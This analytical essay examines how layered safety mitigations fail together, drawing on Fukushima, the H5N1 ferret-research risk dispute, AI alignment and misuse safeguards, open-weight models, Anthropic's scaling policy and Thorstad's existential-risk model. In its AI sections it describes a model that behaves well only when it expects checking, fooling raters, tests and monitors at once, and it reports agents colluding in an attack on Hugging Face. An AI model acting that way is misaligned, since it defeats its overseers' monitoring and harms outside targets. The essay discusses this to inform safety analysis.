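On March 11, 2011, the strongest earthquake ever recorded in Japan shook the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically, as designed. But nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so pumps must circulate water past it, and the pumps need electricity.

Labib and Harris, in *Learning how to learn from failures*, describe how the plant lost one source of power after another. The earthquake cut off the electricity grid, and the emergency diesel generators started. About an hour later, a tsunami roughly 14 meters high came over a sea wall designed for 5.7 meters and stopped the generators, which stood below ground level in the turbine hall. That left batteries, which could last eight hours. Replacement generators were available after 13 hours, but their connection point was under water.

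An accident at one reactor can also undo repairs at another. *PSA Technology Reminders and Challenges Revealed by the Great East Japan Earthquake* (Siu, Compton and colleagues, 2016) reports that crews finished connecting a mobile power supply to one system at Unit 2 on the afternoon of March 12. Minutes later, a hydrogen explosion at Unit 1 damaged the power supply. Assessing each reactor's risk separately would have left out this failure.

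Labib and Harris call the accident a case of double jeopardy because an earthquake and a tsunami struck together. But the earthquake caused the tsunami, so a single event knocked out both the grid and its backup. Suppose a plant loses grid power once every 10 years and has two generators in its basement that each fail 1 time in 100. If all these failures are independent, the plant loses all power once every 100,000 years. Now suppose that once every 1,000 years a flood cuts off the grid and disables both generators. The plant then loses all power about once every 990 years, and more reliable generators in the same basement would make almost no difference.

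Siu and colleagues report that the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded the plant had too little defense in depth against tsunamis and too little protection against common-cause failure of its critical safety functions. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Implementation of Defence in Depth at Nuclear Power Plants* holds that defense in depth remains valid and that the accident reinforced its importance. This is reasonable, but regulators could say the same after any accident, since layers that fail together were evidently not independent, and the position is useful only if inspectors can find the dependence beforehand.

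Several reviewers of the Fukushima accident thought that more probabilistic analysis would have helped reveal which safeguards a flood could disable together. Labib and Harris quote the Japanese government, which admitted that nuclear plants had not always used such analysis effectively, and the British regulator, which said that better use could have helped prevent such an accident from escalating. The reviewers' argument is that an analyst who models a flood as a separate event, and traces everything it would reach, will see the generators, the switchgear and the connection points fail together. Before 2011, most analysts had not done this. Siu and colleagues, who work for the US nuclear regulator, say that the profession generally discounted external floods, even after one hit the French plant at Blayais in 1999.

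They also warn against what they call "game over" modeling, in which the analyst assumes that any flood above a certain height destroys the core. In such a model, only a higher wall reduces the risk. A more detailed model would include the benefit of watertight doors, or of generators in several places. Naomi Hirose, the president of the company that ran the Fukushima plant, later said that seals on the doors could have saved everything.

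The main difficulty is that nobody knows precisely how often very large tsunamis occur, and Siu and colleagues say that some scientists may reject estimating it at all. But an analyst often needs only a rough figure to find the weak point. In the example above, floods that occur once in 10,000 years would still cause ten times as many complete power losses as separate failures.

### The ferret experiments

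Virologists had a similar dispute in 2014 and 2015, over experiments that made H5N1 bird flu transmissible through the air between ferrets. The experimenters used ferrets as stand-ins for people and hoped to learn which changes in wild viruses should worry health officials. Critics feared that an infected laboratory worker might start a pandemic. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the US government paused new funding for such experiments in October 2014 and lifted the pause in December 2017, following advice to set up an oversight framework first.

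The two sides published their calculations in the journal *mBio*. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, based theirs on accident records. American laboratories had reported four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years of work with dangerous agents at biosafety level 3, a high level of containment, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Published models suggested a 5% to 60% chance that one infection with a transmissible flu virus would spread around the world. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year that a laboratory doing this work would cause a pandemic.

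Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's 7 billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. Those assumptions imply 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. The article prints 2 million and 1.4 billion, and the lower figure looks like a slip. They calculated an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year of work in one laboratory, and presented this as an illustration for others to correct. They noted that most of the work is done in laboratories with extra precautions, which might be safer. They also noted that their count of laboratory-years included some at other containment levels, which would make the true infection rate higher.

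Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam did some of the experiments, objected that records from ordinary laboratories did not reflect his precautions. His staff handled the virus only inside airtight cabinets, worked with animals in pairs, and were vaccinated against H5N1. After any possible exposure, they would receive antiviral drugs and go into quarantine. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), Fouchier lowered the estimate for each precaution in turn. He arrived at less than one infection in a million years and, with the chance of spread included, less than one escape in 33 billion years. He called the risk negligible, given that the planet is only 5 billion years old.

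The two results differ by a factor of about 40 million. The table breaks this down into Fouchier's assumptions and gives the objections from Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*:

| Fouchier's assumption | Divides the risk by | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Only infections with viruses count, and there were none | 4 | No evidence shows that virus laboratories have fewer accidents |
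| The rate applies per worker, and he has ten | 3.4 | People with access spend very different amounts of time in the laboratory |
| Sealed cabinets, training and work in pairs make infection rarer | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccination prevents 65% of infections | 2.9 | The accident records already include vaccinated workers |
| Antiviral drugs prevent 80% of the rest | 5 | The records already include treated workers |
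| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 100 | A factor of 5 to 8 is more likely, and only if someone detects the infection in time |
| Quarantine cuts contacts from about 100 to one at most | 100 | The number is arbitrary, and again someone has to detect the infection |
| The virus has adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | Researchers had justified the experiments as a guide to spread among people |

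Some of these objections concern the baseline. If the workers in the accident records already had vaccines and drugs for many of the germs they handled, reducing the rate again for vaccines and drugs counts the same mitigation twice. The evidence for the fourfold reduction for viruses is also weaker than it looks. When an event has not happened in n years, the usual 95% upper limit on its yearly rate is about 3/n. The absence of virus infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is therefore compatible with a rate of up to 0.15% a year, hardly below the original 0.2%, and the limit would be higher if the count included only level-3 virus laboratories. Fouchier added that a decade of transmission studies had produced no infections. If seven laboratories had each worked for ten years, that record would be compatible with a rate of up to 4% a year.

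Most of the gap, however, comes from the two factors of 100. Without them, Fouchier's figure would be once in 3.3 million years. Independence also matters most for these factors, because quarantine, drugs and most of the reduction in shedding work only if somebody notices the exposure. Together, these measures divide the risk by 50,000 in Fouchier's calculation. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, they do nothing for that tenth, except that vaccination would still reduce shedding a little. Together they can then divide the risk by at most about 10, and his estimate rises from once in 33 billion years to about once in 7 million. A stricter quarantine would hardly change the result. One in ten may also be too low, since Lipsitch and Inglesby quote a review of laboratory infections that could find no direct cause for the majority of them.

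A virus can also leave the laboratory by mistake. In three incidents in 2014, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) moved dangerous material out of high containment because they wrongly believed it was harmless. The high-containment laboratory's cabinets, training and vaccinations then all fail together, because they don't protect people in the places the material is taken. Suppose the chance that such a mistake infects someone elsewhere is one in a million each year, and the chance that the infection then spreads is 5%. That route alone would cause an escape about once in 20 million years, more than a thousand times as often as Fouchier's estimate for all routes combined.

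Fouchier replied that none of the CDC incidents had infected anyone. But the incidents are evidence about how often material leaves containment, and his calculation treated such escapes as impossible. In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"* (2015), he conceded that the factor of 10 for containment was an assumption that needed further analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the bird flu viruses that others studied, and that biosafety measures could not stop someone from deliberately removing a virus. He added that his facility had security measures against theft, but that he could not describe them in detail.

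Fouchier was answering *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time* (Klotz, 2015), which accepted his infection rate for the sake of argument but put the chance of spread at 10%. For 30 laboratories working for ten years, that implies a 3 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic. Fouchier said that only slightly more than a handful of laboratories did such work. Even with seven, the chance would be about 7 in a million over the decade, compared with at most 2 in a billion on his figures. A large disagreement therefore remains even if we grant him every precaution against infection.

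The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *An Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific RA* (2017) later calculated a 1.8-in-100,000 chance of a pandemic from ten laboratories over ten years, using numbers largely from an assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Per laboratory-year, that is about 550 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate and 6,000 times higher than Fouchier's highest. The extra precautions at Erasmus MC probably made it safer than an ordinary laboratory, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agree that an impartial assessor should give some credit for them. But a figure of once in 33 billion years requires every precaution to work independently of the others. Lipsitch and Inglesby also called that figure a prime candidate for the correction Ord and colleagues proposed for the chance that an argument is flawed. If there is even a 1-in-1,000 chance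 that Fouchier's reasoning fails and the original 0.01% is right, the estimate rises about 3,000-fold.

### AI alignment techniques

Developers of AI systems also rely on layers. Alignment techniques are methods for making a system behave as its developers intend. No known technique is sure to work, so many researchers propose using several at once. To assess how much protection this adds, Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine how far seven techniques share seven failure modes. A failure mode is a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. If every technique had the same failure modes, using all seven would be no safer than using one.

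Mitigations could fail together if a model behaves well only when it predicts that someone will check. Such a model could get high ratings from people during training, pass the safety tests before release and avoid triggering a monitoring system. All three mitigations would appear to work even though they had failed for the same reason.

Comparing failure modes can show where such overlaps lie, but it does not give a value for β, because developers would also need to know how likely each failure mode is. Two techniques might share six failure modes that almost never occur and differ on the one that does. There is little evidence on these likelihoods for systems more capable than today's.

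Safeguards against misuse can fail together even without a common flaw, because some attackers are much better than others. Suppose 1 attempt in 200 comes from an expert who gets past any given safeguard 90% of the time, while everyone else succeeds about 0.55% of the time. Each safeguard then stops 99% of all attempts. If three such safeguards failed independently, one attempt in a million would get past them all. In this example, about 3,600 in a million do, nearly all of them by experts, who may also be the people most able to do serious harm.

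AI agents running at the same time can also fail together, though their developers may assume they will fail separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposedly isolated from one another acted together in an attack on the company Hugging Face.

### Different layers and joint tests

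Defenders of layered protection can accept this and reply that engineers know how to make shared failures less likely. They can put generators on different floors, buy valves from different manufacturers and have different people maintain them. The checklists for β assign lower values to systems designed this way. In the three-layer example, cutting β from 5% to 0.5% lowers the chance of a triple failure tenfold, to about 5 in 100,000. This is still 50 times the chance if the layers were independent, but it is a large improvement, and no single layer has to become more reliable.

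A layer that fails for different reasons from the others can be worth adding even if it is not very good. Take two similar layers that each fail 1 time in 100 and have a β of 5%. Adding a third of the same kind leaves a 5-in-10,000 chance that all fail. Adding a layer that fails 1 time in 10, but for unrelated reasons, leaves a chance of about 0.6 in 10,000, which is less than an eighth as high. For AI, this is an argument for developing techniques with unusual failure modes, even when they perform worse on their own than another refinement of the standard ones.

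Layers with different designs are not necessarily independent, so someone has to test whether they are. Testing each layer separately gives only the separate failure rates, which don't show whether the layers fail independently. Waiting for joint failures is impractical, because showing with 95% confidence that three layers fail together less than once in a million trials would take about 3 million trials without a joint failure.

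It takes much less work to study only the cases that one layer has already missed. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 attempted misuses against a filter, 1,000 get through, and the developer sends those to a second safeguard that normally misses 1% of attempts. If the two safeguards fail independently, about 10 attempts should get past the second. If 300 do, the second safeguard misses 30% of the attempts that get past the filter, and the pair lets through 300 attempts in 100,000 instead of 10. A result close to 10 would be good evidence that the second safeguard adds as much protection as its 1% miss rate suggests, at least against attacks like those in the test.

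For a virus laboratory, the most useful number would be the share of infections that nobody notices. Regular blood tests of staff could help estimate it, but Lipsitch and Inglesby say many high-containment laboratories do not do them routinely. They also wanted the CDC to publish accidents by containment level so that analysts could calculate proper rates. At nuclear plants, inspectors can find some shared weaknesses before a flood occurs. After Fukushima, inspections of American plants found that failed seals and overlooked paths for water could create significant risk in floods well below the level the plants were built to withstand.

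Testing mitigations together reveals only the shared causes of failure that the testers bring about. A drill for a two-meter flood shows little about whether the mitigations would hold in a 14-meter one. The problem is worse with an AI model that can recognize a test, because the model might behave well until the test is over. The test would then fail along with the safeguards it was meant to check.

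## What mitigation does not reach

A sprinkler system that always works does nothing for the building next door. If a mitigation's coverage is c, the share of inherent risk that arises where it is in force, then a fraction 1 − e of the covered risk remains, along with all of the uncovered risk:

Fraction remaining = c(1 − e) + (1 − c)

With 90% coverage and 99% effectiveness, 10.9% of the risk remains, and most of that is risk the mitigation never touched. Improving the mitigation therefore helps much less than extending it:

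| Coverage | Effectiveness | Covered risk that remains | Uncovered risk | Total remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 0.9% | 10% | 10.9% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.09% | 10% | 10.1% |
| 95% | 99% | 0.95% | 5% | 6.0% |

Coverage is a share of the risk, which can differ greatly from the share of people or companies involved. Suppose nine of the ten chemical plants in a region install a shutoff valve that is 99% effective. If the careful companies volunteered first, the tenth plant might account for half of the region's original risk. Coverage would then be 50%, and 50.5% of the original risk would remain.

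Unlike floods, people who intend harm can also move to wherever the mitigation is absent, as burglars do. Suppose 90% of would-be attackers first try an AI model whose safeguards stop 99% of them, while the other 10% use an unprotected model that serves them just as well. If half of those who were stopped then switch to the unprotected model, the share of attackers who get help rises from 10.9% to about 55%.

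Google says in its safety framework that some mitigations have a "social value [that] is significantly reduced if not broadly applied" to the most capable models, and that adopting them itself would protect society only if all relevant organizations did something similar. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is probably one of these mitigations, since a user who is refused can try another developer's model. Monitoring Google's own models for misaligned behavior would reduce the risk from those models even if other developers did nothing similar.

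### The least careful actor

In a weakest-link problem, the least careful actor determines the outcome for everyone. If ten farmers each maintain a stretch of the same dike, the water comes over the lowest stretch, and raising the other nine doesn't stop the flood. Similarly, if three companies have AI models that could help someone build a biological weapon, a thief needs to steal only one.

Many risks nearly fit this pattern. Suppose ten developers might each independently cause a catastrophe in a given year. Nine have a 0.01% chance each and the tenth has a 2% chance, so the total risk is about 2.1%. If the nine eliminated their risk, the total would still be 2.0%. If the tenth halved its risk instead, the total would fall to about 1.1%.

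A farmer gains nothing by building higher than the lowest stretch, so every stretch may end up low. The other nine farmers might do better to pay for the tenth's repairs. Careful AI developers could similarly share their safety techniques, or support rules that apply to every developer.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Its developer cannot monitor or withdraw those copies, and users can often remove safety training by training the model further. How long a closed model's safeguards matter therefore depends partly on how soon an open-weight model can do the same things.

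*Open-weight models*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, put the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at around three months in October 2025. From January to May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its combined index of capabilities. That is similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer for cyberattacks. In October 2026, the leading open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well in this area as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

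Coverage can be very low if open-weight models lag only a few months behind. Suppose a company adds safeguards that are 99% effective when its model gains a dangerous capability, and attempts to misuse that capability are spread evenly over the next three years. If every attacker switches to an open-weight model once one catches up, a four-month lag means the safeguards cover 11% of attempts and leave 89% of the risk. A seven-month lag leaves 81%. In reality, some attackers would not switch, and open-weight developers can make misuse harder by removing dangerous material from the training data.

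The delay is also valuable in itself if defenders use it. Software companies can look for flaws in their products before attackers get the same tools, but they then have to deliver the repairs. In another study that Epoch AI published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users, so the mitigation's coverage was still zero.

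### Anthropic's commitment to pause

A developer whose safeguards fall short may wonder whether stopping would achieve anything if less careful rivals are close behind. Anthropic used to promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if they did not. It dropped this promise in version 3 of its policy, in February 2026.

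Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak mitigations, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

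Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons when it announced the new version. Its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A single company might be unable to implement some of the strictest safeguards. A RAND report had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible."

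How much a developer achieves by pausing alone depends on the risk. If attackers can get the same help from a rival's model, withdrawing one model changes little. But if the risk is that developers lose control of their own models, a developer that stops removes its own contribution whatever its rivals do. In the example of ten developers, the one with the 2% risk could cut the total to about 0.1% by stopping alone. To justify continuing in such a case, a company has to believe that its presence reduces the risk from its rivals' models by more than its own models add. That may be true of Anthropic, but it is hard to check, and any developer could claim it.

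The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the research institute GovAI. The second version extended this to cases where a rival was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent mitigations. Williams and Freund think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they note that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments. But they doubt that Anthropic would have paused, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, so the change mainly affects future ones, such as security against theft by powerful states, which is now a recommendation for the whole industry.

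The July 2026 version of the policy still contains two commitments to delay, both limited to models that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If some competitors have or will soon have such a model, and Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is probably the most dangerous situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but does not promise to.

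### The dispute over marginal risk

A developer that continues in a close race may argue that its next model makes little difference. This is a claim about marginal risk, the risk that one release adds to what is already available:

Marginal risk = total risk with the release − total risk without it

This is why Google takes other companies' public models into account. If those models are similarly capable and have few mitigations, Google considers the risk added by its own release likely to be low.

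Defenders of marginal risk say that it measures what a developer can change. Nordhaus made the same point about the asteroid that nothing could deflect. A company that withholds a useful model gives up the model's benefits, and it prevents almost no harm if the same dangerous help is free elsewhere.

Critics reply that total risk can grow while every increment looks small. Suppose society would accept a total risk of 1% a year, and developers release a model only if it adds no more than 0.1 percentage points. After 30 releases, the total could be 3% even though every developer followed the rule. Because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, nobody has to justify the total.

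Marginal risks can even add up to zero when the total risk is large. Suppose two companies release similar models to the public, and attackers with access to either one have a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. If access to both gives attackers no further advantage, withdrawing only one model would leave the risk at 1%. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds no risk, yet withdrawing both would eliminate the 1% risk.

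The baseline also makes it easier for companies to reach the conclusion that suits them. Williams and Freund observe that if Anthropic had kept its pause promise and relied on the exception for careless rivals, it would have had an incentive to argue that the marginal increase in risk was small even when it was not. Under version 3, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve any risk report that relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead.

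Publishing both the marginal and the total risk seems sensible to me, because a developer needs the marginal figure to judge what its own decision will change, while a government that can restrict every developer at once needs the total. Anthropic says that third parties with authority over all the leading developers would probably be the best way to implement its recommendations for the industry. Williams and Freund think it follows that Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

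### Small risks over long periods

A mitigation that covers every actor today may not cover later years. Even if it stays in force, a small residual risk accumulates. At a constant 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.5% over a century (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) and 63% over a millennium.

Mitigations also lapse. After decades without disasters, a government may cut the budget of the agency that prevents them. Staff who understand a safeguard may retire, or attackers may learn to get around it. Anthropic, for example, expects to keep meeting its standard for protecting against misuse but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting. A company can also withdraw a promise, as Anthropic did after about two and a half years.

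Suppose a mitigation is 99% effective but has a 2% chance each year of lapsing for good. On average, it will be in force for about 43 of the next 100 years, leaving roughly 57% of the century's risk. If someone restores it after each lapse, taking five years on average, it will be in force about 91% of the time in the long run and leave about 10% of the risk. Raising its effectiveness to 99.9% would make little difference in either case. A lapse can also leave people in more danger than if they had never had the mitigation, as when a levee fails after a town has grown up behind it.

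### Thorstad's Simple Model

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad questions how much people gain by reducing existential risk for only one century. *The Precipice* and similar books argue that the gain could be enormous because humanity might then survive for millions of years. Thorstad replies that if risk stays high, it accumulates over time and makes such a long future unlikely, even if humanity survives this century.

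His Simple Model assumes that each century of human existence has the same value v, that each carries the same existential risk r, and that every existential catastrophe means extinction. He credits the model to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in an earlier working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). The main result takes four steps:

1. **Value the future.** Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r. It then gains v and faces a future just like the one it faced before. If V is the expected value of the future, V = (1 − r)(v + V), which gives V = v(1 − r)/r.
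2. **Value survival.** Surviving this century is worth v + V, which simplifies to v/r.
3. **Reduce the risk.** A mitigation that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, and leaves later centuries unchanged, raises the chance of survival by fr.
4. **Multiply.** The gain is fr × v/r = fv.

The level of risk cancels out. When the risk is high, the same fractional cut saves more probability, but there is less of a future to save. For a mitigation that halves this century's risk:

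| Risk per century | Increase in the chance of survival | Value of surviving this century | Value of the mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 percentage points | 5 centuries | Half a century |
| 2% | 1 percentage point | 50 centuries | Half a century |
| 0.2% | 0.1 percentage points | 500 centuries | Half a century |

In Thorstad's model, even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one century. That is still a lot, since a century with 8 billion people alive contains 800 billion years of human life. Thorstad accepts that some mitigations may be justified by their benefits to people alive today, but he disputes the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than, for example, reducing poverty. Cutting this century's risk by a trillionth would be worth a trillionth of a century, which at today's population is less than one year of one person's life,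 so lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

One could object that halving a 20% risk is probably harder than halving a 2% risk, so Thorstad also considers cutting the risk by a fixed number of percentage points. A cut of one percentage point is worth a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20% and half a century when it is 2%, so people who think the risk is higher should value the same cut less.

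Changing the other assumptions helps less than one might expect. If the value of a century grows steadily, so that the hundredth is worth a hundred times the first, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains fv/r, where v is the value of the present century and r is the risk per century. A 10% cut is then worth 50 present centuries if the risk is 0.2%, but only half of one if the risk is 20%, because at that level humanity is unlikely to reach the more valuable centuries.

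Mitigation is worth more the longer it lasts. In the Simple Model, eliminating all risk for N centuries is worth N centuries. But if the risk is 20% per century, permanently cutting it by 10%, to 18%, is worth only five-ninths of a century, and permanently cutting it by 90%, to 2%, is worth 45 centuries. Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today could reduce risk over millions of years.

### The time of perils

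Thorstad thinks the best reply is that the risk will not stay constant. According to the time of perils hypothesis, which he traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity faces a few dangerous centuries while it learns to manage powerful technology, and much less risk afterwards. If this is right, a mitigation that gets humanity through the dangerous period gives it a good chance of a very long future.

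Suppose the dangerous period lasts N centuries, including this one, with a risk of r in each, and the risk then falls permanently to s. The future after the danger is worth v(1 − s)/s, and the mitigation is worth approximately

fr × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first factor is the increase in the chance of surviving this century, the second is the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries, and the third is the value of the safe future. The full formula adds the gain within the dangerous period, which is never more than fv. If r is 20%, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth the following number of centuries:

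| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

(The text of the paper gives 160 centuries for a two-century period and a later risk of 0.1%, but its formula and table give 16.)

The reply therefore holds only if the danger ends soon and the risk then stays extremely low. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who has the same daily chance for a year. The first should try hard to survive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die before the year is over, so extra safety today achieves little.

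Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Pessimists think the danger comes from powerful technology, and future technology will probably be more powerful still. He examines three reasons for optimism:

- **Greater wisdom.** Humanity might become more patient and united, but he thinks the known trends are much too weak. Uniting all countries, for instance, would increase the population that the largest ones act for by a factor of 20 at most.
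- **Economic growth.** A model by Leopold Aschenbrenner shows that richer societies could spend enough on safety to drive the risk towards zero. But the model ties the risk to consumption rather than to technology, and the result holds only if societies allocate their resources optimally.
- **Settling space.** Colonies would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only 1 in 10,000 per century. A hostile AI or an engineered pandemic could follow people to Mars.

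Thorstad leaves out the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilization under a single authority able to manage the risks. This is a large omission, because many people who expect the risk to fall expect AI to be the reason. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), responding to another of Thorstad's papers in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, thinks there is a real chance that advanced AI would practically eliminate extinction risk for billions of years.

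Bentham's Bulldog also argues that the hypothesis need not be likely to matter. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to one in a million per century. A 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth about 16,000 centuries in that case, which adds 160 centuries to the expected value. If the other 99% of the probability goes to the Simple Model, it adds only about a tenth of a century. Someone who thinks Thorstad is almost certainly right should therefore still value the mitigation at more than a thousand times what his Simple Model gives.

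This is a strong objection to using the Simple Model alone, but the answer then depends on how likely one thinks a very safe future is and how long it could last. If the later risk in the example were one in a billion instead of one in a million, the expected value would be a thousand times higher, and no evidence could distinguish between the two risks. Pascal's mugging raises the same worry. A commenter on the post adds that the case now relies on extra assumptions about what advanced technology can do, which will not persuade people who doubt that superintelligent AI is possible.

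For later risk to be very low, mitigation would also have to reach nearly every group that could cause extinction. A risk of 0.01% per century is about one in a million per year for all of humanity. If there were a hundred such groups, their average risk would have to be about one in 100 million per year and stay that low for thousands of years.
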